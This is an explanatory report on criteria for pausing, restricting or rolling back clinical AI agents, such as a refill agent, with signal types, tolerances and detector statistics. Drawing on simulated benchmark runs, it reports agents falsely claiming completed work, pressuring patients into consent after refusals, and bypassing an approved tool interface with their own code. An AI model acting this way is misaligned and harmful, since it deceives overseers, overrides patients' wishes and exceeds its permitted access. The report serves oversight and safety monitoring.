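# When to Pause or Roll Back an AI Agent: Signals, Thresholds and Clinical Incident Response

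## What it means to pause or roll back an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often in many steps and with limited human input. In a hospital or clinic, it might renew a prescription, submit a request to an insurer or change a patient's medication list. Pausing an agent means stopping it from taking further actions until a person releases it or a stated condition is met. Rolling it back can mean returning it to an earlier version or reversing the effects of its actions, which are separate tasks. Organisations that run agents in live systems need to decide in advance when to pause them or roll them back, because the question usually comes up before there is much evidence. The decision is harder in clinical care because patients depend on the agent's work, so stopping it can also harm them.

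### Why an agent's errors are different

Researchers define "agent" differently. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reserve the term for systems that pursue an explicit goal by planning, keeping track of context, choosing tools, checking intermediate results and adapting what they do next. They don't count a program as an agent merely because it calls outside tools or runs a language model several times in a row. The looser definition above works better for stopping rules, because a rigid pipeline that sends wrong prescriptions to a pharmacy needs to be stopped just as much as a flexible planner that does the same.

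An advisory tool gives a clinician a score or some text, and the clinician decides what to do with it, so a wrong output does harm only if the clinician fails to catch it. An agent's action may take effect before anyone reviews it. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, gives the example of an agent that asks insurers to approve treatments. By the time a staff member looks at a mistaken request, the insurer already has it. The chapter treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety, and that delay grows as the agent gets more autonomy.

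Errors can also multiply during the delay. If an agent opens the wrong patient's record at the first step, every later step relies on that record, and Baydili and colleagues warn that a final answer can look correct even when the steps behind it were unsafe. Old data causes a similar problem, because an agent that last synchronised with the medical record hours ago may choose an action that suited the patient's condition then but no longer does.

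Requiring human approval only partly turns the agent back into an adviser. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that a clinician who approves an order in under five seconds is not really overseeing it, and that someone who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row will look less carefully at the next one. Review after the action is an even weaker safeguard. The chapter accepts it only where staff can readily reverse the actions (which, for a prescription, means before the patient takes the first tablet), where there are too many actions to check each one, and where anomalies surface before they do harm.

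### How far clinical agents had come by late 2026

Most agents in healthcare still do office work. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* (2026) reports a survey of 226 healthcare executives by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain & Company. Of the respondents, 67% used semi-autonomous or fully autonomous agents for billing and payment, 49% for front-office work and 4% for clinical work.

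Other surveys give quite different figures. Imprivata, which sells access-management software, commissioned a poll of 250 US healthcare leaders. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* reports that 28% said their organisation had deployed agents and 44% were running pilots or proof-of-concept projects. The same leaders estimated that agents were involved in about a third of clinical operational workflows, which is hard to reconcile with 4% unless the two surveys defined agents differently. Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026) found that 52.7% of 182 operators had at least one live agentic workflow, but warns that its panel does not yield a national rate. None of these sponsors is neutral, so the figures are probably best read as rough.

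Agents in the research literature also tend to give advice rather than act on it. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of agents that run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. In about 59% of the studies, the agent had no working treatment-planning or prescribing function. In about 98%, it had no way to detect drift, a gradual change in how well the system performs. An agent without drift detection gives no warning when its performance gets worse, so someone has to monitor it from outside.

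Some health systems run agents at high volume, but only for narrow tasks. The American Hospital Association's conference report *Avoiding Missteps* describes an agent at WellSpan Health that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month without a clinician present. WellSpan limits it to safety monitoring and outreach about missed care.

AI prescribing has advanced furthest in Utah, where the state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against a few companies. The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The first of these companies, Doctronic, runs an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. The system was designed as an agent but has so far worked as an adviser. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*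 described a plan for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system would send renewals in that class to the pharmacy by itself. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

Newer pilots plan in advance how to loosen human review. Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah on 5 October 2026. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that moving to each new stage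 requires at least 95% agreement with the reviewing physicians and no missed case that should have gone straight to a physician. A second refill agent, from August AI, will also move from review before it acts to review afterwards.

### An invented refill agent

The rest of this report uses a worked example, similar to the Utah refill pilots, to explain thresholds. The agent, its owners and all its numbers are invented.

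A medical group runs an agent that handles 2,000 prescription refill requests a week. The agent has tools to read the patient's record and pharmacy history, ask the patient questions by message, send a renewal to a pharmacy, write a note in the record and pass a request to a clinician. Its permissions follow a scheme that *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for kidney care, recommends for clinical agents generally, in which the owners fix which actions run automatically, which need a clinician's confirmation and which must go to a clinician outright:

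- Alone, the agent may renew a drug the patient already takes, at the same dose, for 30, 60 or 90 days, if the drug is on a fixed list.
- A clinician must confirm the renewal if a blood test is overdue or the agent finds a possible drug interaction.
- Requests for a new drug, a changed dose or a controlled drug (one that the law restricts because of the risk of abuse) go to a clinician, as does any answer that suggests an emergency.

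The medical group accepts a serious-error rate of 0.1% of requests and regards 0.3% as unacceptable. A serious error is one that could badly harm a patient, such as renewing a drug that a hospital doctor stopped the week before. At 2,000 requests a week, the accepted rate averages two serious errors a week, or 104 a year, and the unacceptable rate averages six a week, or 312 a year. A week with four serious errors is consistent with either rate.

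If a fault goes unnoticed for three days, the agent handles about 860 more requests. At the unacceptable rate, two or three of those would contain a serious error.

Utah's published results could not have supplied these rates because they measure how often physicians agreed with the AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That is 90 times the invented agent's accepted error rate, but wanting more information is very different from finding a dangerous mistake. Early in the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious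 safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk".

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* grades agents from R0, where errors mostly disrupt administration, to R3, where they can cause immediate harm through direct or time-critical action. The refill agent falls between R2, which covers support for clinical decisions, and R3. It acts without a clinician's signature, but there is often some time to catch a wrong refill before it harms the patient, and much of the case for reversing actions depends on having that time.

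### Pausing, restricting, rolling back and withdrawing

Pausing an agent stops it from taking new actions but doesn't undo what it has already done. The agent's work still has to be handled during the pause, so *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that the owners of each clinical agent write down what triggers an automatic pause, who may pause and resume the agent by hand, what staff do instead while it is off, and how often they test the pause switch.

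A restriction removes only some of the agent's permissions. The medical group could stop its agent from renewing blood thinners but let it keep renewing thyroid tablets, or let it prepare renewals that only a clinician can send. A restriction is less disruptive than a pause, but staff need to know roughly where the fault is. If the agent is matching requests to the wrong patients, taking one drug off its list does very little to prevent the errors.

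In April 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing that renewing a prescription requires reassessment and clinical judgement, TechTarget reports. The state restricted the pilot instead of pausing it, removing two drugs from its list, according to HealthDay.

Version rollback returns the agent to an earlier model, set of instructions or configuration. Suppose the medical group installs an update on Monday and finds on Thursday that the new version misreads certain doses. Reinstalling the old version stops the new errors if they came from the update rather than from something else, such as a change in the pharmacy's data. It doesn't correct the wrong prescriptions already sent.

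To reverse prescription renewals an agent issued in error, staff have to find and cancel each one. If the pharmacy has already dispensed the drug, the renewal can't be undone, so staff need a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as calling the patient and issuing a corrected prescription. People use "rollback" to mean both restoring an earlier version of the agent and reversing its actions. This causes confusion because a team can truthfully say it has rolled the agent back while patients still have the wrong tablets at home.

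Permanent withdrawal ends the agent's use, with no plan to restart it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, lets either party terminate it at any time for any reason.

Scope is a separate choice, since each measure can cover one action, one patient or session, or the whole deployment. These are the combinations for the refill agent.

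| Measure | One action | One patient or session | Whole deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Hold one renewal until a clinician has looked at it | Stop all work on one patient's requests | Stop all of the agent's work |
| Restriction | Let the agent draft this renewal but not send it | Let the agent message this patient but renew nothing | Take one drug off the list for everyone |
| Version rollback | Seldom practical | Send this patient's requests to the earlier version | Reinstall the earlier version for all requests |
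| Reversal of actions | Cancel one prescription | Check and correct everything the agent did for this patient | Find and correct every renewal the faulty version sent |
| Permanent withdrawal | Does not apply | Let the patient opt out for good | Retire the agent |

The first report of a problem nearly always concerns a single patient, so the owners often have to choose a scope before they know whether anyone else is affected. If the scope is too narrow, other patients remain exposed to the same fault, while one that is too wide sends 2,000 requests a week back to staff who may have stopped planning for them.

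### From signal to restart

Criteria for these decisions draw on three older practices: software operations, the stopping rules of clinical trials, and medical-device recalls. Combined, they give a seven-step sequence for an agent.

1. Signal: staff and software watch for information suggesting that the agent may be causing harm, before anyone has established the cause.
2. Tolerance: the agent's owners agree in advance what rate or count of each signal they will accept.
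3. Detection: a statistical rule separates a real rise above the tolerance from an unlucky week.
4. Stop: a control outside the agent pauses or restricts it, at the scope that the evidence supports.
5. Takeover: a named person understands the situation and accepts responsibility for it, including the requests still waiting.
6. Repair: engineers restore a sound version while clinical staff reverse or offset what the faulty one did.
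7. Restart: someone with the authority to do so restores the agent's permissions explicitly, for a stated scope and duration.

Some events are so serious that a single occurrence should pause the agent, and the third step is skipped for these stop events. For example, if the refill agent renews a drug to which the patient's record shows a severe allergy, nobody should wait for a second case to find out whether the rate has gone up.

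## The signals that count as errors, policy violations and adverse events

Suppose the refill agent renews a blood thinner for 90 days although the patient's blood test is overdue and no clinician has confirmed the renewal. The agent has broken one of its rules, and the violation appears in its log within seconds. The renewal may also have been a clinical error, depending on what the blood test would have shown, which a clinician may learn a week later. If the dose was too high and the patient has a serious bleed the following month, the renewal has contributed to an adverse event. The medical group may learn of the bleed from a hospital letter, or not at all.

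One renewal can therefore count as a policy violation, an error and an adverse event. The agent's owners still need to count the three separately, because different people or programs detect them at different speeds, and each rate has its own denominator.

### Errors

An error is a wrong or incomplete piece of work, whether or not the agent broke a rule. For each error, the owners need to record what the agent produced, what it should have produced, how badly the difference could hurt the patient and which version of the agent was running. Clinicians and pharmacists find most errors, either when they review the agent's work or when they try to use it. If nobody reviews a renewal, an error in it may stay hidden until the patient opens the packet. The denominator for the error rate should be the number of items somebody checked, which is often much smaller than the number the agent handled.

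The choice of denominator matters a lot in a Stanford pilot. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays for 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit in 2025. The physicians received the drafts by email each morning and could use, edit or ignore them. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the tool wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges over ten weeks. Physicians gave safety feedback on 100 of the summaries.

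The physicians reported omissions in 25 of those 100 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented statements) in two. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm if left unedited. Another 11 had some potential for mild harm, which the physicians mostly thought unlikely. (Stanford University's account gives 21 instead of 11, but that would bring the total to 110.) They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm.

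The summary with the moderate rating was correct that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral antibiotics as a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. The next doctor might have thought the infection still needed treating. TechTarget reports that the rating triggered an immediate adjudication by two independent investigators, who concluded that there was no risk.

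Physicians rated only 100 of the 1,274 summaries, so one such rating is an observed rate of 1%, not 0.08%. With so few ratings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Zero cases of severe harm in 100 summaries is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, which is 30 times the serious-error rate that the refill agent's owners accept.

The 100 summaries weren't a random sample either. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used and on only 12 of the 165 they didn't use. If some went unused because they were bad, the ratings make the tool look safer than it was. The ratings could also make it look less safe, since physicians may be more likely to comment when they find a mistake.

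*Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, cites a pilot in which software that drafts consultation notes did worse. Of 356 notes, 18% had omissions, 11.5% had hallucinations and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. The review warns that an average quality score can hide rare errors of this kind.

Omissions are hard for software to detect because the summary contains no false statement to check. Detecting one requires knowing which facts the summary should include. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, from the team behind the Stanford tool, uses a panel of language models to check for those facts, and reports that the panel can replicate expert judgement reliably enough for continuous safety monitoring.

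### Policy violations

A policy violation is an action outside the agent's permissions or written rules, whether or not harm follows. To detect violations, the owners need a log of every action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends that the log record which agent accessed which resource, for which patient, when, and with what result. For the refill agent, the log would also need to show which rules were in force and whether a clinician had confirmed the renewal.

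An execution gate is software outside the agent that checks each consequential action against the agent's permissions, then allows or blocks it. It can stop a forbidden renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Blocked attempts are worth counting separately from completed violations, because a rise in blocked attempts suggests that the agent's behaviour has changed, while a completed violation means that the gate has also failed.

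The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends tracking how often an agent violates its constraints during multi-step tasks. Owners have to decide whether to divide the violation count by tasks or by actions. If each refill request takes 12 tool calls, four violations a week come to 0.2% of requests but only 0.017% of actions. Requests are probably the better unit for the refill agent, because dividing by actions would make an agent look safer just for making more calls per request. CHAI cites a benchmark in which violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8% across 12 language models, and warns against treating published values as pass marks.

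Some actions fall outside the agent's scope even though no rule mentions them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that is supposed to route messages in a clinician's inbox, but infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that the clinician never asked for. The refill agent, which has permission to send messages, could similarly advise a patient to skip a dose. The log would show that it used a permitted tool, so only someone who read the message would spot the problem.

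Clinicians are often the ones who discover such an action. The chapter calls this "automation surprise" and treats it as a safety event even if the action was correct, because a clinician who doesn't know what an agent may do can't oversee it reliably.

### How agents fail in simulated clinical work

Agents also fail in ways that have no close equivalent in advisory software. *χ-Bench* (CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 75 tasks in a simulator of 20 healthcare apps. The agents had to request an insurer's approval for treatment, review such requests for the insurer, or contact patients and enrol them in support programmes. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software succeeded in 28% of its attempts.

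The researchers sorted all 5,886 failed runs into seven categories, using fixed rules and summaries written by a language model. The last column below lists signals that could reveal each kind of failure in a live system.

| Category | Share of failed runs | What went wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent saw the relevant facts but made the wrong medical or protocol judgement | A clinician's review |
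| Workflow completion | 23.3% | The agent left out a required step | The status of the case, in most instances |
| Abstain or stuck | 15.6% | The agent ran out of time, looped or refused to act | A timer |
| Policy compliance | 13.2% | The agent misread the text of a rule | A reviewer who checks the decision against the rule |
| Tool-use error | 10.7% | The agent made a malformed or misdirected tool call | The error log |
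| Harness fault | 1.0% | The surrounding software crashed | The system log |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | The agent asserted something that its input contradicted or didn't support | A comparison of the claim with the log or transcript |

Roughly half of these failures would leave a trace that software could find without medical judgement, while the rest would need a reader who knows the right answer. These shares may not hold for a refill service, because the tasks were simulated and covered American insurance and care-management work, and newer models have appeared since. The "policy compliance" category is narrower than a policy violation, since it covers agents that tried to apply a rule and misread it.

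Hallucination has the smallest share partly because Chen and colleagues defined it strictly, but the individual cases are worrying. One agent repeatedly got date-format errors when it tried to save its work, then wrote a summary saying it had completed the patient's assessment and care plan, though the system had accepted neither. Another described an insurance review, including a physician's sign-off, without calling any tools.

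Software can catch made-up tool results by checking each action the agent says it completed against the log. The same check catches reports that misstate an action, such as a note that records a 30-day renewal when the prescription is for 90 days. It can run within seconds of the agent's claim, and the error rate is the share of actions reported as completed that fail the check.

Consent is harder to check. Chen and colleagues call it fabricated if the agent records that the patient agreed but the transcript contains no explicit yes, and illegitimate if the patient said yes only because the agent kept reframing the offer after a refusal. They found illegitimate consent in 337 failed runs (5.7%). In one of these runs, a simulated patient with kidney failure said he was doing fine with his routine and complained that every programme adds paperwork. The protocol required the agent to accept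 this refusal and close the case, but the agent continued until he relented, then recorded his consent.

A program can search a transcript for a yes, but recognising pressure takes a careful reader. If nobody reads the conversation, the problem may be discovered only when the patient complains. The denominator for the rate of illegitimate consent is the number of conversations in which the agent asked for consent. Chen and colleagues count illegitimate consent as a failure of clinical reasoning, but the owners of a live agent should also count it as a policy violation because the protocol forbids it.

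Agents sometimes do an approved task in an unapproved way. One agent in the simulator left out part of a tool's name and received error messages that listed the correct names. Instead of using them, it tried to bypass the normal interface and eventually wrote its own program to call the tools directly. A log of the approved interface might miss this, so the owners also need the medical record system's log of who connected to it.

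The last signal specific to agents is an unfinished task that no one is responsible for completing. One agent prepared an approval request for shoulder surgery and found that the form still lacked 16 required fields. It had all the missing information, but it only recommended next steps and stopped. No person had agreed to take those steps, so in a live system the request would not have been submitted and the patient would have kept waiting for approval.

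The problem got worse when Chen and colleagues gave agents 25 cases to finish in one session. In the sessions they inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once, and in the insurance-approval sessions the agents submitted no requests. Software can detect unowned work if every hand-off has a named owner and a due time. Each missed due time counts as a signal, and the rate is the number missed divided by the number of hand-offs that were due.

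### Adverse events and why people under-report them

An adverse event is harm to a patient that care contributed to, including care involving an agent. The record should cover the injury, its severity, the treatment it required and everything the agent did for that patient beforehand. Patients, relatives and clinicians usually detect the harm, sometimes at a hospital where no one has heard of the agent.

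For adverse events, the denominator is the number of patients whose care the agent affected, each followed for a fixed period. Blood thinners cause some bleeding even at the correct dose, so three bleeds among 400 patients don't show that the agent did anything wrong. The owners would need to compare that rate with the rate among similar patients whose prescriptions clinicians had renewed.

Even the count of events is likely to be too low. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) drew on a workshop and interviews with health systems, developers and regulators for *AI Safety in Health Systems*. They note that patients and families typically notice harm early, but that patients mostly can't see the AI tools used in their care. A patient may therefore not report a problem, or may report it without mentioning AI. For example, someone who receives the wrong tablets from the refill agent would probably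 blame the pharmacy.

Staff may not know that a tool uses AI either, and frequent software updates can change its risks without their noticing. Joyce and colleagues also blame gaps in training, governance and communication, and differences in how much clinicians trust the tools. They don't estimate how many events go unreported, so owners have no standard factor for correcting their counts.

Asking staff for feedback helps, but they don't always give it. In another Stanford pilot, described in *An LLM Pipeline to Elevate the Clinician Voice*, 26 clinicians generated 783 summaries with an AI tool and commented on 124 (16%). Staff can also misjudge a tool they use every day. Physicians in the MedAgentBrief pilot thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but Stanford University reports that computer logs showed it saved at most three minutes.

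Some health systems make reporting easier. Duke Health, for instance, has added an AI flag to its safety-report form. Owners can also look for harm themselves, starting from the agent's log. The medical group could list every patient whose prescription the agent renewed in the past 30 days, then check which of them went to hospital. This would find events that nobody had connected with the agent, although a clinician would still have to judge whether the renewal played any part.

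A fall in reports is weak evidence that an agent has become safer, because staff may have stopped reporting. A rise after a training session may only mean that staff have learned what to report.

### Early and late signals

Injuries and hospital readmissions are lagging signals because they appear after the harm. Hospitals commonly count readmissions within 30 days, and in that time the refill agent would handle about 8,600 more requests. Leading signals appear while there may still be time to prevent harm, but their link to it is less certain.

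Near misses are probably the most useful early warning. If a pharmacist sees that the agent has renewed a drug the patient no longer takes, and cancels it in time, the medical group learns about a fault that could have injured someone. Joyce and colleagues point out that near misses are often more common than adverse events, so a pattern can emerge sooner. They also suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to collect concerns that staff wouldn't put in a formal report.

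Clinician overrides are easy to count because the software records each time a clinician rejects or changes the agent's proposal. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of proposals that clinicians reviewed. A rising rate suggests that the agent is getting worse, but *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a rate near zero may mean that clinicians are approving everything without looking. Owners could test for this by having a second clinician review a sample of approved renewals without seeing the first decision.

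CHAI divides escalations, in which the agent passes a case to a person, into reviews that policy requires, appropriate responses to risk or uncertainty, and rescues from a task the agent should have managed. It counts only the rescues as failures. If the refill agent's owners counted every escalation as a failure, they would penalise it for passing requests for controlled drugs to a clinician, as its rules require. A sudden drop in required escalations would be more alarming, because it could mean the agent had started deciding those cases itself.

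Overdue follow-up is an early signal of harm from inaction. An unanswered question about chest pain is dangerous within minutes, while an overdue routine blood test may be tolerable for several days. Each type of task therefore needs its own time limit, because a single count of overdue tasks would hide this difference.

Owners can also watch for changes in the agent's pattern of work. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* suggests pausing an inbox agent if too many messages go to an unusual destination, or an insurance agent if its approval rate with one insurer moves far from normal. These signals appear quickly and don't require anyone to review individual cases, but they can also come from a harmless change, such as a new clinic or a new insurance rule.

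Another possible signal is whether the agent opened the policies it was supposed to apply. In Chen and colleagues' care-management tasks, agents opened 82.3% of the relevant policies in successful runs and 62.9% in failed ones. But opening policies doesn't guarantee accuracy, since agents also opened 66.4% of the relevant policies in runs where they hallucinated, meaning that they contradicted their input or made something up.

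### When most alerts are false

Checking free text usually requires a person or another AI model, and the model will also make mistakes. Suppose the medical group uses a detector to check all 2,000 of the refill agent's cases each week, and 0.2% of them contain a policy violation. The detector flags 90% of real violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of clean cases (its false-alarm rate).

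- Cases with a violation: 2,000 × 0.2% = 4
- Real violations flagged: 4 × 90% = 3.6
- Clean cases flagged: 1,996 × 1% ≈ 20
- Total alerts: 3.6 + 20 ≈ 24
- Share of alerts that are real: 3.6 ÷ 23.6 ≈ 15%

About 20 of the 24 alerts are false, even though the detector classifies 99% of clean cases correctly. Clean cases outnumber violations by 499 to 1, so a 1% error rate among them produces most of the alerts. The detector also misses an average of 0.4 violations a week, or about 21 a year.

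The total number of alerts is also a poor guide to whether the agent is getting worse. If the violation rate tripled to 0.6%, the detector would flag about 11 real violations a week instead of four, but total alerts would rise only from 24 to 31, which reviewers could easily mistake for a busy week. The increase is much easier to see once a person has checked each alert. At ten minutes an alert, checking 24 takes four hours a week.

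A more sensitive detector would hardly help, since even one that caught every violation would have only 17% of its alerts turn out to be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 64%. Alternatively, the group could send each alert to a second detector that confirms 90% of real violations and 5% of false alarms. That would leave about three real alerts and one false one a week, but the pair would catch only 81% of violations. The calculation assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models reading the same text.

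Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. Their first analysis flagged 136 failed runs as possible hallucinations, but a stricter check upheld only 48, or 35%. The same language model was involved in both stages, so the true share could differ.

They also scored runs with fixed checks on the simulator's records and with a language model that graded the work against a list of criteria. The two methods agreed on whether a run had passed only 65.6% of the time. The language model also marked as failures 90.3% of the runs that failed the fixed checks, so most disagreements must have been over runs that passed the fixed checks but not the model's grading. Owners who rely only on fixed checks could miss poor work, but using only a model would leave them with false alarms to sort out.

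### Which signals can stop an agent unaided

Software can safely pause the whole agent when a record is enough to establish that something has gone badly wrong. For example, if the log shows that the refill agent renewed a controlled drug by itself, nobody has to interpret a conversation or decide whether the patient was harmed. The record might be wrong, as when a patient's allergy list is out of date, but the agent still acted against the information it had.

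A signal too unreliable to justify pausing the whole agent can still justify holding a single case. If the agent paused at each of the detector's 24 weekly alerts, it would stop more than three times a day, usually because of a false alarm. Holding only the renewal that triggered the alert would unnecessarily delay about 20 requests a week, or 1% of the total, until a clinician reviewed them. The delay would matter little for most refills, but a patient with one tablet left would need a quick answer.

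These are reasonable settings for the refill agent.

| Signal | What software may do unaided | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Completed action that the permissions clearly forbid | Pause the whole agent | The cause, before any restart |
| Connection to the record system by an unapproved route | Pause the whole agent and cut off its access | Whether it read or changed anything |
| Forbidden action that the gate blocked | Hold the case and count the attempt | Whether repeated attempts have a common cause |
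| Reported action that is missing from the log | Hold the patient's case | Whether the agent made it up or the log failed |
| Obligation past its due time | Assign it to a named member of staff | Whether the delay has put the patient at risk |
| Possible made-up or pressured consent | Hold any action that depends on it | What the patient said and wanted |
| Alert from a language model that checks text | Hold the case | Whether the alert is real |
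| Change in overrides, escalations or general pattern of work | Alert the owners | Whether the agent or something else changed |
| Report of an injury or readmission | Alert a clinician at once and preserve the logs | Whether the agent could plausibly have contributed |

Human confirmation has to be quick, especially after a report of serious harm. The clinician needs to decide only whether the agent could plausibly have contributed, because proving the cause may take weeks. The adjudication in the Stanford pilot is a good model. There, a summary rated as likely moderate harm was found to pose no risk. Switching off the tool after any such rating would have stopped it unnecessarily, and waiting for a second rating would have left the first unexamined.

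## Setting the tolerance for each signal

Stop events, which pause the agent after one occurrence, have a tolerance of zero. The tolerance for most other signals is a rate, because even an agent that works as well as its owners expected will make some mistakes, as would the staff who did the job before.

### Stop events and rates

An event belongs on the stop list if the harm is severe and hard to reverse, and if a properly working agent would almost never cause the event. For example, renewing a drug despite a recorded severe allergy meets both conditions, while sending 30 days of tablets instead of 90 meets neither.

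Some faults should not be judged by their rate, even though agents built on language models can answer the same question differently each time. *Supplementary Table 1*, from a preprint about a set of clinical agents, lists one such fault. The test patient took a blood thinner, had a history of falls and had neurological symptoms. The agent included bleeding inside the skull among the possible causes in some runs and omitted it in others. The developers added a check that fails any answer about such a patient unless it mentions the bleed, rather than setting an acceptable omission rate. This kind of check holds one case and leaves the agent running, which is enough if it catches every instance.

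For signals that do have a rate, the overall error rate can fall while the agent becomes more dangerous. Suppose the refill agent's owners install an update and compare the week before with the week after.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 58 | 34 |
| Serious errors | 2 | 6 |
| All errors | 60 (3.0%) | 40 (2.0%) |

The overall error rate has dropped by a third, but the serious-error rate has tripled to the level the owners call unacceptable. Weighting errors by severity helps, but the result depends on the weights. If a serious error counts as ten minor ones, the weekly score rises from 78 to 94, which could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. If it counts as 100, the score rises from 258 to 634. Any single score also lets an improvement in minor errors cancel out a rise in serious ones, so the medical group would do better with a separate limit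 for each level of severity. CHAI likewise recommends breaking down policy violations by severity and type of rule.

### From a hazard to a number

To set the limits, the owners can list the ways the agent could hurt someone and ask how bad each harm would be, how often it would happen, how soon anyone would notice and whether staff could undo it. CHAI's map of agent risks includes similar factors, such as the severity of harm, irreversible actions and whether a person can override the agent.

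Take the risk that the refill agent renews a blood thinner that a hospital doctor has just stopped.

1. Severity: the patient could have a major bleed and could die.
2. Likelihood: about 60 requests a week are for blood thinners, and in one of every 200 another doctor has recently stopped the drug. If the agent misses a tenth of those, it makes this mistake about 1.6 times a year.
3. Detectability: the log looks normal, because the agent followed its rules using the record it had. The hospital's letter may take five days to arrive.
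4. Reversibility: staff can cancel the renewal until the patient collects the tablets, usually within two days. After that they have to reach the patient.

The letter tends to arrive after the patient has started the tablets, so patients would be injured before a pattern emerged. The medical group therefore removes blood thinners from the agent's list after one confirmed case. The chief pharmacist, who is responsible for this limit, then has staff check the roughly 260 blood-thinner renewals the agent sent in the previous 30 days. The group should expect to do this once or twice a year even if the agent performs as predicted. If that is too disruptive, the group could have a clinician confirm every blood-thinner renewal from the start.

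Many hospitals already run a similar exercise called failure mode and effects analysis. A team scores each hazard from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. The product can be misleading because a rare, fairly detectable fatal error (10 × 1 × 3) gets the same score as a mild, more common one (3 × 5 × 2). It's safer to choose hazards for the stop list by severity and reversibility, and to use likelihood and detectability to set limits for the rest.

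A limit also needs a prescribed response, or the person who sees it crossed must invent one. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends written instructions that cover the trigger, the manual steps that replace the agent, the people to contact and their backups, and the criteria for resuming automated work. It warns against storing the instructions in a system that depends on the failed infrastructure.

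The refill agent's owners might end up with these settings.

| Signal | Tolerance | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal despite a recorded severe allergy | None | Medical director | Pause the whole agent |
| Renewal of a blood thinner that another doctor stopped | None | Chief pharmacist | Take blood thinners off the list and check recent renewals |
| Serious errors of all kinds | 0.1% accepted, 0.3% unacceptable | Medical director | Pause when the agent has probably enough deteriorated (the rule is below) |
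| Minor errors, such as a wrong quantity | 3% of checked renewals over four weeks | Pharmacy manager | Stop installing updates until engineers find the cause |
| Unanswered message about chest pain | None past ten minutes | On-call clinician | Phone the patient, then find out why the message waited |

### Limits in published guidance

Few published limits exist for clinical agents. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) offers one of the most complete sets. It proposes a machine-readable file that accompanies an agent and states what the agent may do, what it must log and which limits apply. The clinical example is a triage assistant, in a test setting, that suggests how urgent a patient's symptoms are. The assistant must pass a case to a clinician if it finds a red flag (a sign of possible emergency), its confidence is below 0.8, a vital sign such as blood pressure is missing, or a patient aged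 65 or over has chest pain. It may never issue a diagnosis or a prescription.

| Part of the card | Settings for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Detectors | Confidence below 0.8; any missing vital sign; a bias-drift score of 0.1 or more; a red flag; an intake longer than 300 seconds |
| Targets over 30 days | A median of 15 minutes until a clinician has taken over and reviewed a case; clinicians judge 90% of escalations warranted |
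| Automatic failures | The assistant issues a diagnosis, issues a prescription, or triages a patient without vital signs |
| Response to an automatic failure | The card's backout plan |
| Routine review | Every 14 days, under the clinical governance board |

The card separates stop events from rates, as a clinical agent needs, and the software that checks each card rejects any with no automatic failures. If a vital sign is missing, for example, the case routinely goes to a clinician, and the assistant triggers the backout plan only if it triages the patient anyway. Mavračić names that plan but does not set out its steps, so a hospital would still have to decide whether it means pausing the assistant, restricting it or returning to an earlier version.

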